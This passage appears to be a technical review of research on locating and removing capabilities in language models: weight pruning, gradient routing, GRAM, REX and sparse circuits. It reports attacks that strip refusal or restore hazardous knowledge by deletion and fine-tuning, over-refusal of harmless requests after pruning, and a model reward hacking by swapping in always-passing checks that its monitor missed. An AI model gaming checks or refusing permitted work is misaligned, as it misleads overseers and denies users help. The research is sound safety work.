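Deleting the harmful-answer weights did little damage on general tests, apart from a drop in instruction following. The researchers suspected that the models would do worse on harmless requests close to forbidden subjects, so they wrote ordinary questions about personal finance. Llama refused 2% of them before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model now apologised first in 73% of cases and the 32B model in 46%. The clearest damage was to behaviours closely related to the target, whereas superposition predicts damage to behaviours with no obvious connection to it.

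Further training reverses much of the deletion's effect. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought back harmful answers, although many of them had no usable content. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened the protection. Afterwards, harmfulness was 88% lower in the pruned Llama model than in the intact one, but only 32% lower in the pruned Qwen2.5 32B than in its intact version.

The deleted weights are necessary for much of the models' harmful answering, but they are far from the whole mechanism. The redundancy example suggests one reason some of the ability survives. The researchers computed every score on the intact model, so a backup that matters only after the first deletion could score close to zero. They describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense".

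### The search for a safety subspace

Researchers have also looked for safety in directions that span many weights. Several defences, including Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, assume that the directions in which alignment training moved a model's weights are specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models.

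They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions in which each matrix had changed most as the candidate safety subspace. They then projected later fine-tuning updates onto this subspace, much as Safe LoRA does, to separate the part of each update inside it from the part outside. For example, if the subspace contains only the first of two axes, an update of (3, 4) has 9/25, or 36%, of its squared length inside. If the subspace were specific to safety, updates from harmful training should have a larger share inside it than updates from harmless training.

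Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and found that the same share of both kinds of update lay along the main alignment directions. Keeping only that part of an update preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part along random directions, but this was true for both mathematical skill and harmfulness. Any change along the main alignment directions seems to have a strong effect.

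Next, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and tried to filter out the harm. In Qwen2.5 3B, mathematical accuracy and harmfulness rose and fell together. One filter setting gave 63% accuracy and a harmfulness rating of 1.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and another gave 69% and 1.83. But training on the mixture had raised this model's rating only from 1.47 to 1.99, so a filter that selectively removed harm would be hard to detect.

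They also compared the main directions of the different updates. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and alignment training should overlap most, since they push safety in opposite directions. But the strongest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. In a similar comparison of activations, two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts. However, most of the variation between prompts comes from subject and wording, so a small feature, such as a single direction for refusal, could exist without affecting this result much.

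These findings seem to contradict those of Orgad and colleagues, who describe harmful answering as largely separable, but the two studies tested different things. The 80,000 weights that Orgad and colleagues might delete from Llama 3.1 8B average about 360 in each of its 224 large matrices, the smallest of which has over four million entries. A subspace built from the largest overall changes could easily miss such a sparse set. Orgad and colleagues also removed an existing ability from an aligned model, whereas the other study tried to filter new training.

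Both results can therefore be right. An aligned model can have a few weights that matter mainly for harmful answers, while harmful fine-tuning acts along the same broad directions as any other fine-tuning. Only the general conclusions conflict. The claim that safety is entangled with everything else is too strong if deleting a few weights does limited damage, as is the claim that harmful behaviour is separable if a short training run can restore it by another route. The subspace results suggest that some of the benefit of defences such as Safe LoRA comes from undoing part of the fine-tuning, whatever its direction.

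### Pruning as a safety measure

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, offer deletion as a practical way to make models safer. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task on their own. They propose that aligned models still contain "unsafe tickets" left over from pre-training. Their method needs no slopes, so it runs on modest hardware:

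1. Collect the model's own answers to a range of prompts, label them safe or unsafe with a classifier, and choose 32 varied examples of each.
2. Score each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it receives during the answer. Divide the score on unsafe answers by the score on safe ones.
3. Find the matrix with the highest scores and delete 10% of its weights.
4. Recompute the scores and repeat until about 3% of the model's weights are gone.

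A weight's size is the same for safe and unsafe answers, so it cancels out in step 2's division, and the score mostly compares how active the weight's input is in the two cases. This is much like Pochinkov and Schoots's score for neurons. A greedy search takes the best matrix each time, while a beam search keeps several candidate models and compares their losses on safe and unsafe answers.

Si and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B Instruct. The refusals in the table are of harmless requests that look suspicious.

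| Treatment | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Answer quality, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Deleting 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Repeated scoring matters, because deleting the same share of weights in one pass ruined the model's answers. The greedy search took under eight minutes and 18 gigabytes of memory. Beam search also lowered the success rate of four jailbreak methods from 46–54% to 1–22%.

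The safer model refused twice as many harmless requests, and its answers were noticeably worse. Two larger Mistral models balanced safety and usefulness better. In Mistral Small, unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.3% to 24.3% and answer quality fell from 8.90 to 8.06. In a version of Llama 3 8B that fine-tuning had made less safe, refusals of harmless requests fell from 43.0% to 24.3%.

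Much of the improvement in Mistral 7B probably comes from refusal. After pruning, the model refused 93.2% of harmful requests, up from 55.7%. Si and colleagues did not test the pruned model with refusal disabled or after further fine-tuning. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in a slightly later version of the same model, their own deletion method achieved only 12%. So the evidence that pruning removes an "unsafe ticket" is weak. To count as a ticket in the original sense, the deleted weights would also have to produce unsafe answers on their own, and Si and colleagues tested only what happens without them.

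The method also deletes 3% of the model's weights, whereas Orgad and colleagues' method deletes at most about 0.001%. This difference may help explain the loss of quality, although the two studies measured quality differently.

### Making refusal harder to delete

Anyone who can download a model's weights can try to delete the ones that support refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, defend against this by building redundancy into refusal during training. Their method, ABS-Align, works as follows:

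1. Rank the MLP neurons by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. The top-ranked ones are the safety neurons.
2. Set the most important safety neurons to zero and train the rest of the model to refuse, using DPO.
3. At regular intervals, set the next most important group to zero and continue training.
4. When all the safety neurons are off and training is complete, restore them to their original values.

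During training, the model has to learn to refuse without its original safety neurons. Once those neurons are restored, it should have two sets of neurons for refusal, like the redundant pair in the earlier example. Training used 1,000 preference examples and 1,000 examples of ordinary or harmless requests.

The table gives results before and after ABS-Align. In the first three tests, which try to disable refusal from inside the model, harmfulness runs from 0 to 1. The last column is the average success rate of ten tests that reword harmful requests.

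| Model | Neuron deletion, first method | Neuron deletion, second method | Removing a refusal direction | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 41.6%, 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.75, 0.05 | 48.3%, 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74, 0.33 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.30 | 53.1%, 33.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.09 | 68.8%, 27.2% |

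ABS-Align also uses the first deletion method to find safety neurons, so a model might have become resistant to that method alone. The results of the other tests make this unlikely. Tripling the number of deletion rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

Experiments on Gemma separate the effect of switching off safety neurons from the effect of extra safety training. Ordinary DPO on the same examples lowered the score in the first test from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38, and the gradual method lowered it to 0.23. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko suggest that a model without any of its safety neurons has too little safe behaviour left to build on and loses general ability.

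With these gains, the models still refused only 1% to 4% of requests that sounded alarming but were harmless. These rates probably understate over-refusal, because the training examples included 150 requests from the same collection as the 100 test requests. Scores on general tests mostly changed by three points or less, but truthfulness scores rose by 9 to 14 points.

Nobody has shown directly that refusal became more widely distributed. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko infer it from the fact that deletion failed, and acknowledge that they do not measure it. They also leave fine-tuning attacks out of scope. Training on a few examples can undo ordinary refusal, so a developer who releases a model's weights needs to know whether redundant refusal withstands such training any better.

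### Compression that weakens refusal

Engineers who prune a model to save money usually do not intend to change its safety. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that decides which parts of the model to skip for each batch of prompts. A part that matters for refusal may do little on ordinary text, so a method that ranks parts by their general importance may discard it.

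Their remedy first runs a small sample of the prompt's activations through a few layers. If the result is more similar to stored activations from harmful prompts than to those from harmless ones, the method reserves some of the remaining capacity for the parts most active on harmful prompts. With 30% pruning, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of prompts from a jailbreak dataset, compared with 38% with the ordinary version of the method and 32% with random pruning.

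Patel and colleagues also checked how often each pruned model matched the unpruned one on whether to refuse. At 30% pruning, their table gives 74% agreement for Llama with the remedy and 62% without it, and 86% and 82% for Qwen2.5 14B. Some Llama figures in the text differ from the table, so the size of Llama's improvement is uncertain. Even with the remedy, pruning changed about a quarter of Llama's decisions. The study covers one family of pruning methods and three models, too little to show how much compression weakens safety in general, but it gives developers a good reason to repeat their safety tests on the compressed model before releasing it.

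## Training models so that a capability can be removed

Deleting a capability from an ordinary model starts with a search for the weights behind it, which training has usually mixed with weights that other abilities need. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that none of four methods for locating knowledge after ordinary training beat edits made without locating it. Some researchers therefore choose the location in advance. They control which weights learn from which data, so that a capability builds up in a known part of the model, then delete that part after training.

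### Data filtering as the baseline

A developer can also keep knowledge out of a model by filtering the relevant documents out of its training data. Researchers treat this as the gold standard of removal, because a model never trained on a subject has no suppressed knowledge of it for an attacker to recover.

Filtering depends on labels, and good labels are expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier that catches 98% of documents on hazardous biology, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering also produces one model with one set of abilities, so a company that wants to offer virology capabilities to a vetted laboratory and withhold them from everyone else has to train two models.

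### Gradient routing

In each training step, the model predicts the next token in the forward pass, and the software computes each weight's gradient in the backward pass. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) left the forward pass unchanged and multiplied gradients in the backward pass by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask of 1 lets that part of the network learn from the example, and a mask of 0 prevents it. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, said in a talk of the same name that they let the learning happen but try to control where it happens.

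A model with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Suppose its output on virology questions is a + b and the right answer is 1. Both weights start at zero, and each training example moves them in proportion to the remaining error. The developer will delete b after training.

| Training | Final a | Final b | Output without b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Routing, all examples labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
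| Routing, half the examples labelled | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Filtering, half the examples labelled | 1 | – | 1 |

In the third row, labelled examples change only weight b, while unlabelled ones change both weights, so b changes twice as fast as weight a and ends up producing two thirds of the answer. Filtering drops the labelled examples, but training on the unlabelled half is still enough for weight a to produce the whole answer. Routing can therefore remove more than filtering when labels are incomplete.

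Cloud and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect in real networks and called it absorption. They trained a language model with 303 million weights and, wherever the next word was "California", let the training update from that example pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. Afterwards that dimension was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had never routed. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

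They also used routing to remove a topic from a small model of children's stories. They added extra neurons, limited how much the original neurons could learn from stories about forests and trees, deleted the extra neurons, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed the topic better than every alternative they tried, including filtering.

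### Selective Gradient Masking

The 2024 method masked the gradients of activations. The backward pass hands those gradients on to earlier layers, so blocking them also disturbed weights that the researchers wanted to train normally. It left a gap as well, because the matrix that carries a neuron's output back to the residual stream could still learn from the unwanted text. Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, computes every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero. It has a rule for each kind of training text:

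| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole model | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Removable weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

The second rule gives the model practice at working without the removable part.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They labelled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, treating 10% of the other articles as confidently non-biology and the rest as unlabelled. For comparison, they also filtered the training text. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine,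 chemistry and the environment.

They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A 5% penalty means that an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 5% less compute than its full training run used. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one elsewhere.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
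| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The method removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. Its compute penalty on general knowledge is 5% in this analysis and 6% elsewhere in the paper. The filters have negative penalties because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other text. On the same budget, the masked model's general knowledge corresponds to about 14% less compute than the weak filter's (0.95 ÷ 1.10). At this model size, a simple filter removed nearly as much biology with a much lower penalty. Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to do worse in frontier models, which may learn a good deal from the few biology documents that the filter misses.

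#### Relearning

To test whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers fine-tuned all of each model's weights on half biology and half other text. They counted the biology tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's original loss.

| Removal method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

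RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a finished model to turn its activations on the unwanted subject into noise. Its quick recovery agrees with Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearning tends to hide facts. The full training data held about 137 million biology tokens, and the masked model needed roughly two thirds of that amount to relearn the subject, which is close to learning it afresh. The masked model's small advantage over the weak filter may only reflect its worse general knowledge. When the researchers compared it with a less fully trained weak-filter model that had the same general loss, the two followed the same path in the later stages of relearning.

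#### Leakage from unlabelled text

In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the largest model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text leaking into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

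When the researchers also measured gradients without masks, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the weights reserved for Spanish than in the others. Once labelled examples have made some weights useful for a subject, unlabelled examples mostly continue to train those weights.

A developer might want to keep the model from before deletion for trusted users. The standard version of the method is poorly suited to this, because biology can use so few weights that the model had an 85% compute penalty on the subject even before deletion. Relaxing the masks and reserving more neurons reduced that penalty to 30%. Deletion then raised it to 88%, which is somewhat less than filtering achieves.

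### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, makes several capabilities removable at once. Researchers at the company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to every MLP for each restricted subject:

output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

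Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the first subject's module, and m₁ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The core weights consist of the core, the attention heads and everything else that the subjects share.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled with a restricted subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the core weights with probability p |
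| General | Core, plus one random module with probability q | Every active part |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | All weights |

#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, record how its loss falls, and ask when it reached the loss of the model they are testing:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss) ÷ (steps in the ordinary model's full training run)

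A compute ratio well below 1 can correspond to a modest difference in how well two models predict text. Suppose the ordinary model's loss after s steps is 10 × s^(−0.1), which gives 4.27 after 5,000 steps and 3.98 after 10,000, when training ends. A model that finishes training with a loss of 4.27 has a compute ratio of 0.5, because the ordinary model reaches that loss in half the steps, but its final loss is only 7% higher.

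#### Children's stories

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers gave four restricted topics their own modules in a model with 26 million weights, using p = 0.3 and q = 0.5. They compared it with five models trained on filtered data, one on the 44 general topics alone and four that each added one restricted topic. The table also includes MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text. In the LoRA version, the researchers trained the core on general stories, froze it, and trained one adapter for each restricted topic.

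| Method | General topics | Restricted topic kept | Restricted topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column with one training run instead of five. Even a filtered model has a ratio of 0.78 on topics it never saw, because much of predicting a story is knowing ordinary English. The difference is clearer in the text the model generates. Given a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model wrote about an alien when the alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

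The probability p controls how strict the separation is. Raising p from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The second ratio rose because the core learned more of the material meant for the modules.

#### Four dual-use fields

The second test used a model with 800 million weights. Its general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialist or proprietary code. Each field had about 40 million tokens. Including scientific papers in the general data helped ensure that the virology module would learn virology instead of the format of a paper.

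Here p was 0.5, so the core still learned from about half of the restricted batches. Both GRAM and LoRA came close to filtering's results on general text, kept fields and removed fields. Filtering needed five times as much training compute. The attack, fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens from each removed field, mostly undid MaxEnt but had little effect on the other methods. It was much weaker than the relearning test on Wikipedia biology, and Roland and colleagues expect more data to partly restore even a filtered model's ability.

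#### Larger models

Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with restricted text fixed at 1% of the general data. The results for GRAM and LoRA were close to those for filtering at every size. As the models grew, the ratio on removed fields fell and fine-tuning recovered less. They trained the two largest sizes only once. GRAM's unusually good result on virology at 5 billion weights seems to come from a change in how they combined gradients.

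The larger models' greater resistance to fine-tuning is partly due to the design of the test. The attacker had 500,000 tokens at every model size, which is about 22% of the amount of virology text in the smallest model's training data and about 0.2% of the amount in the largest model's. The attack therefore became weaker as the models became larger.

In a shorter account of the work, Roland and colleagues add that, despite the falling ratio, bigger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and training the largest took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training the smallest. A bigger model can therefore fall further behind its own baseline and still be better at virology than a smaller model with nothing removed. A developer worried about a fixed danger, such as useful help with a pathogen,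 would have to measure that danger directly.

#### Half the labels missing

In the last main test, the researchers stripped the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM trained on it with every module on. After deletion, GRAM's ratio on the removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. GRAM also lost more on general text, where its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

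This is good evidence for absorption in a model that learned from realistic text, but it overstates GRAM's practical advantage over filtering. A developer with half the labels could train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest, so filtering could probably do better than 0.85. The researchers also removed labels at random, so every kind of virology text still had some labelled examples.

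### Combining modules and adapters

Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, so one training run gives 16 configurations, where filtering would need 16 runs. Configurations with several modules on are useful only if the modules work together, but no two restricted modules are on at once during labelled training. Roland and colleagues tested the hardest case by turning on all four. Performance on virology stayed the same as with the virology module alone. When they added four LoRA adapters together, performance fell in every category.

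They have no clear explanation for the difference, but the type of module is probably not the cause. In models with 100 million weights, small MLPs and LoRA adapters gave similar results, both as modules in GRAM and when trained afterwards on a frozen core. This suggests that the training method is the cause, though a direct test would combine several modules of each type.

One plausible cause is double counting, which can also spoil merges of whole models. The core under the LoRA adapters is frozen, so each adapter has to learn separately whatever the four fields share, perhaps a technical style of writing. In GRAM, the core keeps learning from some of the restricted text, so it can learn the shared part and leave each module to learn what is specific to its field.

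GRAM turns on random modules during general training, which may also help. In the story model trained without them (q = 0), the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, so an active module made the model worse on unrelated text. With q between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At q = 1, the core came to rely on an active module, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79.

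### Removable experts in an existing model

GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking both require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to achieve the same separation in a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Published in October 2026, it has four steps:

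1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in excess of general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can neither use nor change them. Both train the router, with extra penalties that steer hazardous text towards the new experts and general text away from them.
3. Delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.
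4. Put the new experts back for instruction training, and delete them again before releasing the model.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives biology scores for three models. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excluded the life sciences.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
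|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Full method: fine-tuning with the new experts, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

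Deletion alone removed only about a third of the above-chance score in two models and a sixth in Gemma. Most of the hazardous knowledge was still in the original experts and shared weights, and RMU produced most of the reduction. The choice of experts did matter, since deleting the same number of random original experts from Intern-S2 lowered its score only from 79.4% to 78.9%.

Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. But before RMU, the model scored 62.9% without them, so much of the same knowledge must also have been stored elsewhere in the model. Part of the gain may come from the new experts bypassing the damage that RMU did.

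The advantage of REX appears after fine-tuning, by which point the models treated only with RMU have recovered almost completely. The models in the last two rows start from the same cleaned weights, so comparing them shows how much it helps to keep the new experts in place while the model learns to follow instructions. Updates related to biology can go into the experts, and deleting the experts then removes those updates.

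Only the developer has that option. Someone who downloads the released model has no removable experts, so further training would resemble the second-to-last row, where scores returned to between 56% and 65%. The training data in that test was chosen to exclude the life sciences, whereas an attacker would use biology texts. The full method held up better on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with final scores between 27% and 34%.

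General ability fell modestly. The cleaned Qwen model scored 77.2% on MMLU, down from 82.4%. Across the three models, 57–75% of the decrease on MMLU came from ten biology and health subjects, so the method also removes harmless knowledge close to the target.

### When labels miss the same thing every time

Absorption works when unlabelled text resembles labelled text, but a real classifier may consistently miss one kind of document, such as virology papers in a language it handles badly. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error when removing reward hacking rather than knowledge.

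Researchers added two adapters, one permanent and one removable, to a finished model. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a monitor that detects only some forms of cheating. Answers that the monitor flagged changed only the removable adapter, at double strength, while other answers changed both. The researchers also trained the model on similar tasks that offered no chance to cheat, with only the permanent adapter on. After training, they deleted the removable adapter.

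In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to reach a target number by arithmetic and return its answer with the code that checks it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by dropping the rule that each number may appear only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using the first trick and learned the second, which it used in about 26% of attempts. A version with both adapters but no routing cheated in about 22%. With routing, cheating fell almost to zero after deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

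Tricks that the monitor could not detect never became common in the routed run. The result therefore mainly shows the benefit of leaving the reward unchanged, since without a penalty, training did not push the model toward those tricks. It is weaker evidence about whether the removable adapter would have absorbed them.

Six toy tasks with a much smaller model bear on that more directly. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Training with routing suppressed the undetected word as well as the detected ones. But in these tasks the researchers also penalised flagged answers when the permanent adapter was working alone, so routing may not account for the whole effect. The two words also serve the same function in a sentence, so a class of hazardous documents that looks nothing like the labelled ones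 would be a harder test.

### From experiments to released models

Language models need instruction training before most people can use them, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation that GRAM creates. Many requests in instruction data mix topics, so a question about vaccines could teach the core some of the virology that pre-training kept out of it. The results for REX suggest keeping the modules in place during instruction training, but also show that some knowledge returns even then.

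Deletion also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. A model without a virology module could still use its general abilities to reason about a virology paper in its prompt. Filtered models have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect Selective Gradient Masking to share it. A company that controls access to its model can screen prompts, but nobody can screen them for a model people run on their own computers.

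Loss on text is an indirect measure of danger. The GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking experiments measure how well a model predicts virology or biology text. A model could predict such text slightly worse yet still give useful help, or predict it well without being able to plan an experiment. Some capabilities may also be impossible to separate. For example, finding a flaw in a program and repairing it require much of the same knowledge.

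Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights, and using the method in a full production system would add considerable complexity.

### Knowing where and knowing how

Cloud and colleagues argue that safety does not require a full understanding of a model's internals. Controlling a few critical properties, such as where hazardous knowledge is stored, might be enough for strong guarantees. On this view, gradient routing is an alternative to reverse engineering a model.

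Knowing where a model stores knowledge does allow some predictions about its behavior. For example, deleting a module labeled "virology" should make the model worse at predicting text about viruses and spare the rest. Roland and colleagues checked this kind of prediction word by word in a few sentences chosen as illustrations. Deleting the nuclear physics module raised the loss on words like "fission" and hardly changed it on ordinary words. They also found that increasing a module's strength from zero to full gradually restored the model's ability in that subject, with no effect on general text.

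These tests show what a module contributes but not how. The module is also not sufficient by itself, since it relies on the core for language and reasoning, and the core has learned some virology of its own. The California experiment comes closer to an explanation because it gave one dimension a known meaning, which the researchers confirmed by steering with it. But it doesn't explain how the later layers turn that dimension's value into sentences about California.

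Routing could still make interpretability research easier by narrowing the search to a single module. In the 800-million-weight model, each module has 49 million weights, about 6% of the total. But the training rules don't encourage each neuron in a module to represent one concept, so superposition is as likely there as elsewhere in the model.

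## Training sparse models whose circuits can be read

Gradient routing controls where a model stores a capability, but the weights inside each module are as hard to read as those in any other network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the computation readable. During training, they force nearly every weight to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After training, they prune the model for one task at a time, which isolates the circuit behind that task without teaching the model anything new.

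### Keeping most weights at zero

The models are small transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers. Each training step has two parts:

1. Compute the gradients and update every weight as usual, including those currently at zero.
2. In each matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

If a matrix holds 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.05 after an update and the limit is two nonzero weights, the researchers keep 0.9 and −0.7 and set the others to zero. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough to replace another. The limit falls gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers also let only a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero.

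Each position in the residual stream's list of numbers is a channel. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every channel, so the model can spread one concept over many channels. A model whose neurons each have only a handful of connections can do little of this.

At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but made the model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections can then form more patterns and each neuron has fewer connections. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

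### Finding a circuit with a learned mask

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set or "+=" if it holds a string.

A circuit here is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

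To find a circuit, they give every node i a mask entry mᵢ, which replaces the node's activation xᵢ with

x′ᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)μᵢ

When mᵢ is 1 the node works normally, and when it is 0 the node stays at μᵢ, its average over the training text. A learned number τᵢ sets the entry, which is 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the τ values, to minimise

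task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how heavily the search penalises size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the software substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it computes gradients. Finally, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the task loss reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

This search found much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores did. One likely reason is that such scores rate each node separately, while the nodes kept by a learned mask have to work together.

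Part of the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models follows directly from sparsity. If a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. The edge count is still meaningful, because anyone explaining the circuit has to account for every edge.

The circuits passed tests of sufficiency and necessity, but those tests compare average performance on a narrow set of prompts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average values is an imperfect check, and that full confidence would require a stricter test of whether each part works as described.

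### Closing a quotation

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. The clearest is the 12-node circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

It relies on the way an attention head moves information. The head computes a query q for the current token, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each token i in the text so far. It then outputs a weighted average of the values:

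output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with aᵢ = exp(q × kᵢ) ÷ [exp(q × k₁) + exp(q × k₂) + …]

A token whose key matches the query gets most of the weight. The circuit uses this in two steps:

1. In the earliest MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the "any quotation mark" signal as its key and the "which kind" signal as its value. Its query on the last token is always positive, so it copies the kind of mark to the place where the model has to close the string.

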